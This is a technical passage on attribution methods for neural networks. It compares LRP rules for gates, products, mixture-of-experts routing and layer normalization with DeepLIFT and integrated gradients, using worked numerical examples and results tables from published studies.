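*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) compares four ways of dividing relevance at these products. The signal-take-all rule, which Arras and others had proposed in 2017, gives all the relevance to the signal, which is the same as freezing the gate. The half rule splits the relevance equally. The other two rules divide it in proportion to the inputs of the sigmoid and the tanh, one using their signed values and the other their absolute values.

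The intuitive argument for signal-take-all is that a gate controls the flow of information but isn't itself the information. The chapter also gives a mathematical argument, which expands the product of gate and signal around the nearest point where it is zero. A sigmoid gate is never zero, so the product is zero only where the signal is zero, and expanding around that point gives the gate no relevance.

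This second argument does not apply to a transformer's gated MLP, because SiLU is zero at $g=0$. For a plain product of two numbers, the nearest zero is found by setting the smaller factor to zero, so the same expansion would give all the relevance to that factor, whether it was the gate or the signal.

In the experiments on standard LSTMs, signal-take-all clearly did better than the other rules. In one experiment, Arras and colleagues took a network trained to rate the sentiment of movie reviews on a five-point scale and deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences, in order of relevance. Signal-take-all was among the best methods at finding the words that the network's accuracy depended on, while the half rule and both proportional rules were little better than deleting words at random. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) also found that signal-take-all consistently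 did better than other recent rules on standard LSTMs.

A second experiment used a task with a known answer. The researchers trained 50 tiny LSTMs, each with one memory cell and 17 parameters, to add two numbers hidden in a longer sequence. The relevance of each number should then be proportional to its value:

| Rule | Correlation, first number | Correlation, second number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
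|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 99.95% |
| Half rule | 0.29 | 0.51 | 54% |

The half rule's poor results in LSTMs may be due more to the sigmoid than to the equal split. These rules pass the gate's share of relevance to the weighted sum inside the sigmoid, and the epsilon rule then divides by that sum. When the sum is close to zero, the gate is half open and can receive a lot of relevance, so the division can produce very large scores of either sign. A SiLU gate avoids this problem because its output approaches zero as its input does. This is a reason not to treat the LSTM results as evidence against using the half rule in transformers.

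Signal-take-all failed on a simple game in which an agent collected coins that counted only if it had already picked up a moneybag. The researchers trained a modified LSTM, with fewer gates and a sigmoid in place of the tanh, to predict the final reward from the sequence of moves. The network learned to store the fact that the agent had the bag and to use it to open the gate of a coin counter. Signal-take-all gave the moneybag no relevance because its whole effect passed through the gate. The half rule and the proportional rule both gave it some.

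The heatmaps from the game clearly show what freezing a gate can miss, although they cover individual episodes rather than an average over many. Whether a gate carries information depends on what the network has learned to do with it. This may also explain why signal-take-all did worse on the adding task when the LSTM had more memory cells. Arras and colleagues suggest that these networks may have used gates to store the numbers.

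### MambaLRP and its ablations

MambaLRP, the method of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, combines frozen gates with the half rule. A Mamba layer keeps a state $h_t$, which it updates at each token $x_t$ and reads out as $y_t$:

$$h_t=\bar A_t h_{t-1}+\bar B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t h_t$$

The model computes $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ from the input, so each term is again a product of two input-dependent quantities. MambaLRP treats all three as constants, as CP-LRP does with attention weights. The block then multiplies $y_t$ by a gate, which is the SiLU of another linear layer's output. MambaLRP applies the identity rule to the SiLU and the half rule to the product.

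The researchers acknowledge that they could also have frozen the gate, but argue that the half rule better preserves the direction of the gradient. The derivatives of $ab$ with respect to $a$ and $b$ are $b$ and $a$. The half rule halves both, whereas freezing sets one of them to zero.

They also tested the choice, along with the other rules. For each input, they removed tokens or image patches starting with the least relevant, then repeated this starting with the most relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the predicted class's logit. A larger area means a better ranking. The models were the two from their conservation test, the 130-million-parameter Mamba and the image classifier, Vim-S:

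| Version | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All MambaLRP rules | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Ordinary derivative at the SiLU | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Ordinary derivative at the gate | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Frozen gate | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| Ordinary derivative in the state update | 0.577 | 0.144 |

The identity rule made little difference, about 2% on both models. The ablation has no error estimates, so the direction of such a small effect is uncertain. The small size is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which the two multipliers differ mainly for neurons near zero, whose outputs are small.

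The gate mattered more. Using the half rule instead of the ordinary derivative at the product raised the score on SST-2 from 1.721 to 1.978. Both methods give the two branches equal relevance, but the ordinary derivative gives each branch twice as much, so the comparison isolates the effect of getting the total right. The doubling distorts the ranking because it compounds with each gate. A path that runs back through five gates counts 32 times as much as it should relative to one that stays in the residual stream.

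The frozen gate also conserves relevance, but it did worse than the ordinary derivative, which doesn't. On both models, sending relevance to the wrong place did more harm than doubling the amount. Conserving relevance helped when the division between the branches stayed the same, but a rule that conserved relevance didn't necessarily divide it well.

There is similar evidence from transformers. Ali and colleagues had not discussed gated MLPs, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to them by freezing the gate. Using the half rule instead improved the results on both Llama 2 and Mixtral. The half rule has since become the usual choice for gated MLPs. *RelP*, for example, lists it for multiplicative gates, alongside the identity rule for GELU and SiLU.

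### The gamma rule for linear layers

The linear layers of an MLP also allow a choice. When large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the epsilon rule produces scores much larger than the relevance that arrived. The gamma rule reduces them by giving extra weight to the terms that have the same sign as the sum. Write $c_{ij}=x_iw_{ij}$ for input $i$'s term in neuron $j$, and $c_{ij}^+$ for the same term with negative values set to zero. If the sum $z_j$ is positive, the rule is

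$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{c_{ij}+\gamma\,c_{ij}^+}{z_j+\gamma\sum_k c_{kj}^+}\,R_j$$

If $z_j$ is negative, the rule boosts the negative terms instead. Consider a neuron without a bias whose two terms are 10 and −9, so that $z=1$, and let a relevance of 1 arrive:

| $\gamma$ | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the epsilon rule without a stabilizer) | 10 | −9 |
| 0.05 | 7 | −6 |
| 0.25 | 3.57 | −2.57 |
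| Infinite | 1 | 0 |

Every row sums to 1, so conservation does not help in choosing $\gamma$ either. A larger $\gamma$ makes the scores less noisy but hides more of the evidence against the output.

Achtibat and colleagues use the rule to counter what researchers call gradient shattering, the tendency of gradients in deep networks to vary erratically and resemble noise. They found the effect to be strong in vision transformers. After a search over rules and values of $\gamma$, they settled on 0.25 for convolutions and 0.05 for most linear layers, and kept the epsilon rule for the linear layers inside attention. They then scored the rankings by deleting pixels and measuring the area between the two curves, as in the MambaLRP tests:

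| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP with the epsilon rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| CP-LRP with the gamma rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP with the gamma rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

On these three image models, the choice of rule for linear layers mattered far more than the choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the gamma rule because the researchers chose its settings with the same kind of deletion test, but tuning alone seems unlikely to explain gains this large.

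In language models, Achtibat and colleagues saw sparse attributions without visible noise, so they kept the epsilon rule. They suggested that the difference may be because text is discrete, but did not test this. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tried the gamma rule on Mamba language models and found no discernible improvement.

The rule's benefit also varies among image models. On Vim-S, applying it only to the convolutions raised the score from 4.684 to 4.715, but also applying it to the linear layers lowered the score to 4.196. Achtibat and colleagues list the need to adjust $\gamma$ as an open problem for vision transformers.

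Another reason to be cautious with text is that negative scores can be informative. When Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to explain how Flan-T5, a language model, had picked the number 18 out of a passage, the method gave that token the highest relevance and gave other details, including the numbers 27.7 and 132, a mixture of positive and negative scores. They conjecture that this contrast reflects how the model told similar quantities apart. A large $\gamma$ would suppress part of that contrast.

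### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

Some language models replace the single MLP in each block with several, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. A small linear layer, the router, gives every expert a score. The layer keeps the $k$ highest scores, turns them into weights $s_i$ with a softmax, and adds up the chosen experts' outputs in those proportions:

$$\text{MoE}(x)=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k}s_i\,\text{MLP}_i(x)$$

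Each term is again a product of two quantities that depend on the input. Freezing the router's weight $s_i$ sends all the relevance into the expert. AttnLRP applies the half rule, which sends half the relevance to the expert and half to $s_i$. The half sent to $s_i$ then passes through the softmax to the router's scores.

Much of the router's half of the relevance may never reach the router's scores. Suppose the layer picks two experts with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and each expert's output would raise the logit by 4 at full weight. The weighted contributions are then 3 and 1, and the half rule assigns 1.5 and 0.5 to the two weights. But shifting weight from one expert to the other would not change the logit, and AttnLRP's softmax rule gives both router scores zero relevance, so the softmax absorbs all 2 units. The router scores receive relevance only if the chosen experts affect the logit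 differently. If the softmax covers only the chosen experts and the model picks one per token, the router scores receive none, because that expert's weight is always 1.

The scores of the experts that were not chosen also receive no relevance, so the attribution cannot show why the router did not select them. Sending relevance to the router still seems worthwhile, because Achtibat and colleagues found that on Mixtral it made AttnLRP considerably better at locating the answer to a question in the accompanying text.

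## DeepLIFT: attributing a difference from a reference input

The identity rule multiplies by a GELU's output divided by its input, which amounts to comparing the neuron with one whose input is zero. DeepLIFT, described in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), makes the comparison explicit and lets the user choose the reference input. It runs the network on the input of interest and on the reference, such as an all-black image, and then explains why the outputs differ.

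Let $t$ be the output on the actual input, $t^0$ the output on the reference, and $\Delta t=t-t^0$. Every neuron $x_i$ has its own change $\Delta x_i$. DeepLIFT gives each neuron in a layer a contribution $C_i$, and the contributions must add up to the change in the output:

$$\sum_i C_i=\Delta t$$

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. It is LRP's conservation property with the change in the output in place of the output itself.

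### Multipliers and the Rescale rule

A multiplier is a neuron's contribution per unit of its own change, $m_{x_i\to t}=C_i/\Delta x_i$. It resembles a derivative, except that the change has a definite size. Multipliers also combine as derivatives do. If the neurons $x_i$ feed a layer of neurons $y_j$, then

$$m_{x_i\to t}=\sum_j m_{x_i\to y_j}\,m_{y_j\to t}$$

Shrikumar and colleagues prove that this chain rule is consistent with summation-to-delta. Software can therefore implement rules for single operations only and compute every score in one backward pass.

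For a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight. The bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels in the difference. The neuron from the epsilon rule example has inputs 2 and −1, weights 3 and 2, and a bias of 1. It outputs 5, or 1 when both inputs are zero. With zero inputs as the reference, DeepLIFT gives the two inputs contributions of 6 and −2, which sum to the output's change of 4.

For an activation function $f$ with input $z$, the Rescale rule sets

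$$m=\frac{f(z)-f(z^0)}{z-z^0}$$

This is the slope of the chord, the straight line between the two points on the function's curve. When $z$ is very close to $z^0$, the rule uses the derivative instead, to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

The Rescale rule gives $x$ a nonzero score in the saturated function $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$, where gradient times input gave zero. With a reference of 0, the chord has a slope of 0.5, so $x$ receives the full change of 1. Shrikumar and colleagues use a version with two inputs, $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$, both equal to 1. Setting either input to zero on its own doesn't change the output, so deleting inputs one at a time also gives both a score of zero. The Rescale rule gives each input 0.5.

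DeepLIFT also prevents sudden jumps in the scores. For $\text{ReLU}(x-10)$, gradient times input gives $x$ a score of 0 when $x = 9.9$ and a score of 10.1 when $x = 10.1$, where it also assigns −10 to the bias. Between the same two inputs, DeepLIFT's score for $x$ rises only from 0 to 0.1, as the output does.

### The chord slope of a GELU

With a reference of zero, the chord slope of a GELU is $\Phi(z)$, the identity rule's multiplier. Any other reference gives a different slope.

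Suppose a neuron's input is −1 on the reference and 1 on the actual input. Its output rises from −0.159 to 0.841, a change of exactly 1.0. The table shows what each multiplier predicts for this step of 2:

| Multiplier | Value | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative at −1 | −0.083 | −0.167 |
| Identity multiplier at −1 | 0.159 | 0.317 |
| Chord slope from −1 to 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Identity multiplier at 1 | 0.841 | 1.683 |
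| Derivative at 1 | 1.083 | 2.167 |

The derivative at −1 has the wrong sign because the curve is still falling there. The identity multiplier has the right sign at both ends but is too small at one and too large at the other. The derivative is correct for very small changes, and the identity multiplier is correct for a change from zero.

### Inputs that cancel each other

The chord slope depends only on the total input to the neuron, so the Rescale rule can miss an input whose effect another input cancelled. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes the minimum of two numbers as $\min(x_1,x_2)=x_1-\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. With $x_1=3$, $x_2=1$ and a reference of zero, the Rescale rule gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1, although the output depends on both.

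Their alternative, the RevealCancel rule, separates the change in a neuron's input into the sum of the positive terms, $\Delta^+$, and the sum of the negative terms, $\Delta^-$. It credits the positive part with its average effect over two cases, one where it comes first and one where the negative part is already present:

$$\Delta y^+=\tfrac12\big[f(z^0+\Delta^+)-f(z^0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(z^0+\Delta^-+\Delta^+)-f(z^0+\Delta^-)\big]$$

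The formula for $\Delta y^-$ swaps the two parts. The two formulas give the Shapley values of a two-player game. In the example, both numbers now receive 0.5.

In the small GELU network from the previous section, terms of 3 and −4 gave an output of −0.159, and the identity rule gave the inputs 0.476 and −0.635. RevealCancel gives them much larger values, 1.42 and −1.58, because the first input would have produced an output of about 3 without the second. RevealCancel also works when an input has switched the neuron off. If the terms are 3 and −8, the output is almost zero and the identity rule passes back almost nothing, but RevealCancel gives the inputs about 1.5 and −1.5.

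Passing relevance through inactive neurons can also add noise, since the activity below them may be meaningless. Shrikumar and colleagues found evidence for both effects. On handwritten digits, they erased up to 20% of an image's pixels to make a network mistake one digit for another. Choosing the pixels with RevealCancel worked better than using gradient times input, integrated gradients or the Rescale rule. On simulated DNA, the network had to detect sequences containing both of two short patterns. The other three methods sometimes gave one of the patterns a score of zero or less even though both were present. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this, but the scores were less noisy when the convolutional layers kept the Rescale rule.

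### Integrated gradients, and where the two methods part

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, also starts from a reference. It moves the whole input from the reference $x^0$ to $x$ in a straight line and averages the derivative along the way:

$$R_i=(x_i-x_i^0)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x^0+\alpha(x-x^0)\big)\,d\alpha$$

The scores always sum to $f(x)-f(x^0)$. For a function of one input, the average derivative between two points equals the chord slope, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, so integrated gradients and the Rescale rule agree on a single GELU. In the example above, both assign the input the full change of 1.0.

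They can disagree once neurons with several inputs feed other neurons. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that compute the same function:

$$f=\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\big),\qquad g=\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$ both output 1, and with both inputs at zero both output 0. The scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are:

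| Method | Network $f$ | Network $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| Epsilon rule | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |

In network $g$, the first ReLU on $x_1$ is active for the last two thirds of the straight path, and the outer ReLU for the last half. Changing $x_1$ affects the output only while both are active, which is half of the path, so the average derivative of the output with respect to $x_1$ is 1/2. The Rescale rule instead takes an average slope for each ReLU separately, 2/3 and 1, and multiplies them to get 2/3. The results differ because the product of two averages is generally not the average of the products.

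Sundararajan and colleagues argue that an attribution should depend only on the function, not on how a network computes it, and call this implementation invariance. They report that both DeepLIFT and LRP violate it. LRP's epsilon rule satisfies it on these two networks, because on ReLU networks the rule equals gradient times input. Its scores sum to 2 because the bias receives −1. But LRP's rules for transformers depend on the implementation, since the half rule gives different shares when a gated MLP is written as a product of three factors instead of two.

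Integrated gradients is invariant but takes more computation than DeepLIFT, which needs one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 gradient computations to bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the right total, and between 100 and 1,000 for a translation model. Invariance also doesn't settle every disagreement about how to divide credit. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller number, as the Rescale rule does, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" whether an equal split would be better.

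### When the methods are equivalent

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that three of these methods differ only in what they substitute for the derivative of each activation function:

| Method | Slope used at the activation function | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $f'(z)$ | $x$ |
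| Epsilon rule | $f(z)/z$ | $x$ |
| DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule | $\big(f(z)-f(z^0)\big)/(z-z^0)$ | $x-x^0$ |

The conditions for equivalence follow from the table, if one ignores the epsilon rule's stabilizer:

- The epsilon rule equals gradient times input if every activation function is a ReLU, because $f(z)/z$ is then the derivative. This holds even with biases.
- The epsilon rule equals DeepLIFT with an all-zero reference if the network has no biases and every activation function outputs zero at zero. Every hidden neuron is then zero on the reference, so the two slopes coincide.
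- All three are the same on a linear model with a zero reference, and so are integrated gradients and deleting one input at a time. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) adds that, apart from LRP, which it leaves out of the statement, these methods then give exact Shapley values.

GELU and SiLU meet the second condition, so LRP with the identity rule is equivalent to DeepLIFT with a zero reference on any plain MLP without biases. In BERT or GPT-2, the biases give hidden neurons nonzero reference values, so the two methods differ. The proofs also don't cover networks that multiply one computed quantity by another, as attention and gated MLPs do.

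Ancona and colleagues defined sensitivity-$n$ to compare the methods where they differ. A method has this property if the scores of any $n$ inputs sum to the change in output when all $n$ are removed together. They prove that no method in their comparison has it for every $n$ unless the model is linear, because one number per input cannot represent how inputs interact. Summation-to-delta covers only the case where $n$ is the total number of inputs, so it barely constrains the scores of smaller groups.

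They then measured how closely the two quantities correlated, using 100 random subsets of each size on about a thousand examples per dataset. Deleting one input at a time worked best for small subsets. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT better captured the joint effect of many inputs, and their results were nearly identical on most networks. The exception was an LSTM that classified movie reviews, where DeepLIFT failed, probably because of the LSTM's gates.

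### Products

The Rescale rule covers functions of one input, and Shrikumar and colleagues gave no rule for products. Ancona and colleagues used the ordinary derivative for products, as the public DeepLIFT code did at the time, and found that summation-to-delta no longer held. In their example, $\text{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ with $x_1=3$, $x_2=1$ and a zero reference, the output changes by 2 but each input receives 2, so the attributions total 4. Gradient times input causes the same doubling.

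An exact split exists. For factors $a$ and $b$ with reference values $a^0$ and $b^0$,

$$ab-a^0b^0=\Delta a\,\frac{b+b^0}{2}+\Delta b\,\frac{a+a^0}{2}$$

Each factor's contribution is its change multiplied by the average of the other factor's actual and reference values. This is also the factor's Shapley value if a missing factor takes its reference value, and integrated gradients gives the same result for a single product.

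The formula contains both of LRP's main rules for products. Take the attention weight of 0.5 and the value of 4 from the first section, and let the value be zero on the reference:

| Attention weight on the reference | Share of the weight | Share of the value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The first row is the half rule and the last is freezing, so choosing between AttnLRP and CP-LRP at this product can be seen as choosing a reference. Freezing is exact if the head would have attended the same way on the reference input, and the half rule is exact if the weight would have been zero, though a softmax never outputs exactly zero. The middle row corresponds to a head that attends equally to ten tokens.

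Researchers who applied DeepLIFT to text before transformers also froze the gates. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) treats the gates of recurrent networks as weights in both DeepLIFT and LRP.

### Softmax and normalization in published code

DeepLIFT has no standard version for transformers. In *Whatcha lookin' at?*, Arkhangelskaia and Dutta (2019) applied it to a BERT model that answers questions about a passage. They had to write their own backward pass because attention has multiple inputs and uses inner products. On a question about when Beyoncé became popular, the model seemed to focus on separators and punctuation in early layers and on the answer, "late 1990s", at the output. Arkhangelskaia and Dutta judged the heatmaps by eye, so the results are weak evidence that the scores were right.

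Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, now covers more operations. It implements the Rescale rule but not RevealCancel, and applies the exact symmetric split to products, including the matrix products in attention. It usually breaks a softmax into steps and has a rule for each. It subtracts the largest score from all the scores to prevent numerical overflow, then exponentiates, sums and divides.

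The subtraction step can assign credit to the wrong score. Suppose two attention scores are both 0 on the reference input, and 0.01 and 5 on the actual input. The second token's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.993, almost entirely because its own score rose. But after the subtraction, the second score is 0 in both runs, while the first moves from 0 to −4.99. Captum's rules therefore assign the whole change of 0.493 to the first score and nothing to the second. Integrated gradients assigns them −0.001 and 0.494, which also sum to 0.493.

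A softmax defined as a separate PyTorch module gets a different rule, which divides each weight's change by the change in its own score and ignores the other scores. Lightrun's *Large DeepLift delta with BERT explicit softmax init*, a copy of a 2020 software issue, describes a BERT model on which the error in the total grew from about 2 to over 12 million after its softmax was defined as a separate module.

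Captum has a rule for GELU but none for SiLU, LayerNorm or PyTorch's fused attention function, so it uses their ordinary derivatives. If a programmer writes out RMSNorm as squares, a mean, a reciprocal square root and a product, Captum applies its rules to those steps. Two implementations of the same model can therefore get different attributions, a practical example of the problem Sundararajan and colleagues raised.

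It is simpler to explain the logits than the final softmax outputs, and Shrikumar and colleagues recommend doing so because probabilities saturate. If a sigmoid's input is the sum of two numbers, values of 50 and 0 get scores of 0.5 and 0, but values of 100 and 100 get only 0.25 each. Shrikumar and colleagues also subtract each input's average contribution over all classes, to remove effects that raise every logit equally. An earlier DeepLIFT paper, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), makes the same correction by subtracting the average weight.

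Another way to avoid these difficulties is to explain only the top of the model. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) applies a version of DeepLIFT to the last of ModernBERT's 22 layers, so the backward pass skips nearly all of the attention layers.

### Choosing a reference for text

Unlike an image, a sentence has no natural blank state to use as a reference. The most common choice is to set every token's vector to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues found that this works well, and suggest that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector would represent a word with no importance. They acknowledge that an all-zero vector is not a valid input to a text model. Ancona and colleagues call zero a reasonable choice, "although arbitrary".

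In a Llama-style model without biases, all-zero token vectors make every hidden value and every logit zero. With this reference, the scores add up to the whole logit, as LRP's do, but normalization can produce large scores of opposite sign. Suppose an entry of 2 passes through an RMSNorm whose root mean square is 1, with a stabilizer of $10^{-6}$. The layer multiplies the entry by 1 on the actual input and by 1,000 on the all-zero reference. The symmetric split then gives 1,001 to the entry and −999 to the scaling factor, which sum to the output of 2. The −999 is spread over all the entries of the vector, so the two shares need not cancel at any one entry.

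Integrated gradients has a related problem. If the token vectors have a root mean square of 1, the first normalization layer's output reaches 96% of its final size in the first 1/300 of the path, so evenly spaced steps can easily miss most of that change.

A reference made of real tokens avoids all-zero vectors. A demonstration on Hugging Face describes the padding token and the unknown-word token as popular choices for integrated gradients. Both have learned vectors, but the model may never have seen anything like a long run of either in training. One can also average the scores over several references, as Shrikumar and colleagues did with shuffled DNA sequences. The SHAP library does this with a set of background examples, so its scores account for the difference between the output and the average output on that set.

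Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For a language model, the reference is often another prompt. To learn why a model continues "The keys" with "are", one could use "The key" as the reference and explain the change in the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The two prompts need matching token positions. If they differ in only one token, summation-to-delta assigns the entire change to that token, so the input scores add no information. The scores of internal neurons and heads are more useful because they show how the difference reached the output.

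Running LRP on both prompts and subtracting the scores is not equivalent. Consider a neuron that computes $\text{GELU}(a+b)$, where $a$ is 1 in both prompts and $b$ rises from −2 to 0. The output rises by 1.0, and only $b$ has changed:

| Method | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule | 0 | 1.0 |
| Identity-rule scores, second prompt minus first | 0.683 | 0.317 |

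Both rows sum to 1.0, but the subtraction gives most of the credit to $a$, the input that stayed the same. This happens because the identity rule compares each prompt with zero, and $a$ contributes more relative to zero when $b$ no longer suppresses the neuron.

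## Rules for layer normalization

Gradient times input roughly doubles the relevance at a gate but loses almost all of it at a normalization layer. Most LRP variants for transformers deal with this loss by treating the divisor as a constant. This restores the total, but it ignores any influence a component can have on the output by changing the divisor.

### Why the relevance collapses

LayerNorm's mean subtraction and learned scale are linear, so gradient times input conserves relevance there, and the learned shift is an ordinary bias. The loss comes from the division. Let $x$ be the vector after mean subtraction, with $N$ entries and variance $v=\frac1N\sum_i x_i^2$. The layer then computes

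$$y_j=\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}$$

Multiplying every entry by $\alpha$ multiplies the numerator by $\alpha$ and the variance by $\alpha^2$. Differentiating with respect to $\alpha$ and setting $\alpha=1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}=\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}-\frac{x_j\,v}{(v+\epsilon)^{3/2}}=\left(1-\frac{v}{v+\epsilon}\right)y_j$$

The factor is the same for every output, so it applies to the total relevance too:

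$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{v}{v+\epsilon}\right)\sum_j R(y_j)$$

Ali and colleagues prove this result for LayerNorm, and the earlier figure of about one millionth comes from it. The same proof works for RMSNorm, with the mean square of the entries in place of the variance. Half the relevance would survive if $v$ equaled $\epsilon$, but $v$ is normally far larger.

There is also a geometric explanation. If one ignores $\epsilon$, every output vector has the same length, so the outputs all lie on a sphere. Moving the input straight toward or away from the origin leaves the output at the same point. *Simulated Adoption* (2026), a study of how language models resolve conflicts in context, writes the derivative of $x/\|x\|$ as

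$$\frac{1}{\|x\|}\left(I-\hat x\hat x^\top\right),\qquad \hat x=\frac{x}{\|x\|}$$

Multiplying a vector by the matrix in brackets removes its component along $x$. The gradient at the layer's input is therefore perpendicular to $x$. The sum of gradient times input is the dot product of the gradient and $x$, so it is zero whatever the later layers compute.

### An example with two entries

Suppose an RMSNorm receives the vector (3, 4) and the output to explain is the sum of the two normalized entries. The root mean square is $\sqrt{12.5}\approx3.536$, so the normalized entries are 0.849 and 1.131, and the output is 1.980.

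Raising the 3 slightly increases the numerator, which adds $1/3.536=0.283$ per unit to the output, and increases the divisor, which subtracts 0.238 per unit. The derivative is therefore 0.045, and multiplying it by 3 gives a score of 0.136. For the 4, the divisor's effect is larger than the numerator's, so the derivative is −0.034 and the score is −0.136.

The two scores have opposite signs and sum to zero, although both entries contribute positively to the output of 1.980. If the divisor stays fixed at 3.536, the scores are 0.849 and 1.131, which sum to the output.

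### What the residual stream preserves

Relevance can return to the embeddings through the residual stream, which bypasses each attention layer and MLP along with the normalization in front of it. If a transformer were only a chain of normalization layers, gradient times input would shrink the total relevance about a millionfold at each one.

The total relevance that reaches the embedding can be misleading. Suppose the embedding is (3, 0), an earlier layer has added (0, 4), and the output is the second normalized entry, 1.131. At the final normalization, gradient times input gives −0.407 to the 3 and 0.407 to the 4. The 0.407 goes back into the layer that added the 4, where that layer's own normalization reduces its total to about zero. The −0.407 goes directly to the embedding and becomes its total relevance. It is negative because a larger embedding would make the final normalization shrink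 the 4 more.

The same happens in any model that normalizes before every layer and again at the end. Ignoring the stabilizers, the total relevance of the embeddings is the negative of the total relevance of all the layers' updates. It tends to be lower when the updates raise the logit more. This may partly explain why Ali and colleagues found relevance sums that were almost anticorrelated with the output on MNIST.

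### The frozen-scale rule

Ali and colleagues propose freezing the divisor, which makes the rest of LayerNorm linear, and then applying the usual rule for linear layers. If $c_{ij}$ is $1-\frac1N$ when $i=j$ and $-\frac1N$ otherwise, the rule is

$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,c_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k\,c_{kj}}\,R(y_j)$$

where $x$ is the vector before mean subtraction. The divisor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. In RMSNorm, each entry's relevance simply passes through unchanged: $R(x_i)=R(y_i)$.

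Mean subtraction makes every output depend on every input. For example, if a LayerNorm's inputs are 1 and 3, their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so the outputs are −1 and 1. For the output of 1, the rule assigns the input 3 a score of $3\times\frac12=1.5$ and the input 1 a score of $1\times(-\frac12)=-0.5$.

Adding 100 to both entries would leave the outputs unchanged but change the scores to 51.5 and −50.5. Scores for single entries can therefore be large and mostly cancel. Scores for whole components are more sensible. A component that added the 100 to both entries would correctly receive $50-50=0$, because the mean subtraction removes its contribution.

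Achtibat and colleagues use the same rule in AttnLRP, describing it as the epsilon rule for the mean subtraction followed by the identity rule for the division. *RelP* also uses it, to estimate the effects of activation patching. The rule improved token rankings in Ali and colleagues' deletion tests.

### Does a Taylor expansion justify the rule?

Achtibat and colleagues call freezing the divisor a heuristic and set out to derive it from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by a straight line at a chosen point. They choose the point where every entry is zero. The derivative of one entry's output with respect to any other entry is zero there, so each output depends only on its own entry:

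$$y_i = s\,x_i+b_i$$

Here $s$ is the slope at zero and $b_i$ is whatever the line fails to explain. Since $b_i$ belongs to an equation with only one input, they give its relevance to that input too. The input then receives

$$R(x_i)=(s\,x_i+b_i)\,\frac{R(y_i)}{s\,x_i+b_i}=R(y_i)$$

The slope cancels, so the result would be the same for any slope. In fact, the line is a very poor approximation. With $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ the slope at zero is $1/\sqrt\epsilon=1{,}000$, so the line predicts an output of 3,000 for the entry of 3, whose actual output is 0.849. The remainder of about −2,999 cancels almost all of this. (Achtibat and colleagues write the slope as $1/\epsilon$, which would make the approximation even worse but would cancel just the same.)

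The derivation mostly restates the rule. Its only substantive step is expanding at zero, where the entries do not affect each other's outputs. At the actual input, each entry affects the others' outputs through the divisor, which is the same interaction that freezing the divisor ignores.

A different expansion point gives a different rule. According to Achtibat and colleagues, one earlier LRP variant expanded at the actual input and divided the remainder equally among all the entries. They warn that this can be numerically unstable, but it also conserves relevance. The table applies it to the vector (3, 4), with the sum of both normalized entries as the output again. It also includes Shapley values, with a missing entry counted as zero:

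| Method | Score of the 3 | Score of the 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.136 | −0.136 | 0 |
| Frozen scale | 0.849 | 1.131 | 1.980 |
| Expansion at the actual input, remainder split equally | 1.126 | 0.854 | 1.980 |
| Shapley values | 0.990 | 0.990 | 1.980 |
| Drop in output when the entry is deleted | 0.566 | 0.566 | 1.131 |

Three of the methods conserve relevance, but one ranks the 4 higher, one ranks the 3 higher, and one ranks them equally. So neither conservation nor the Taylor framework uniquely determines the frozen-scale rule.

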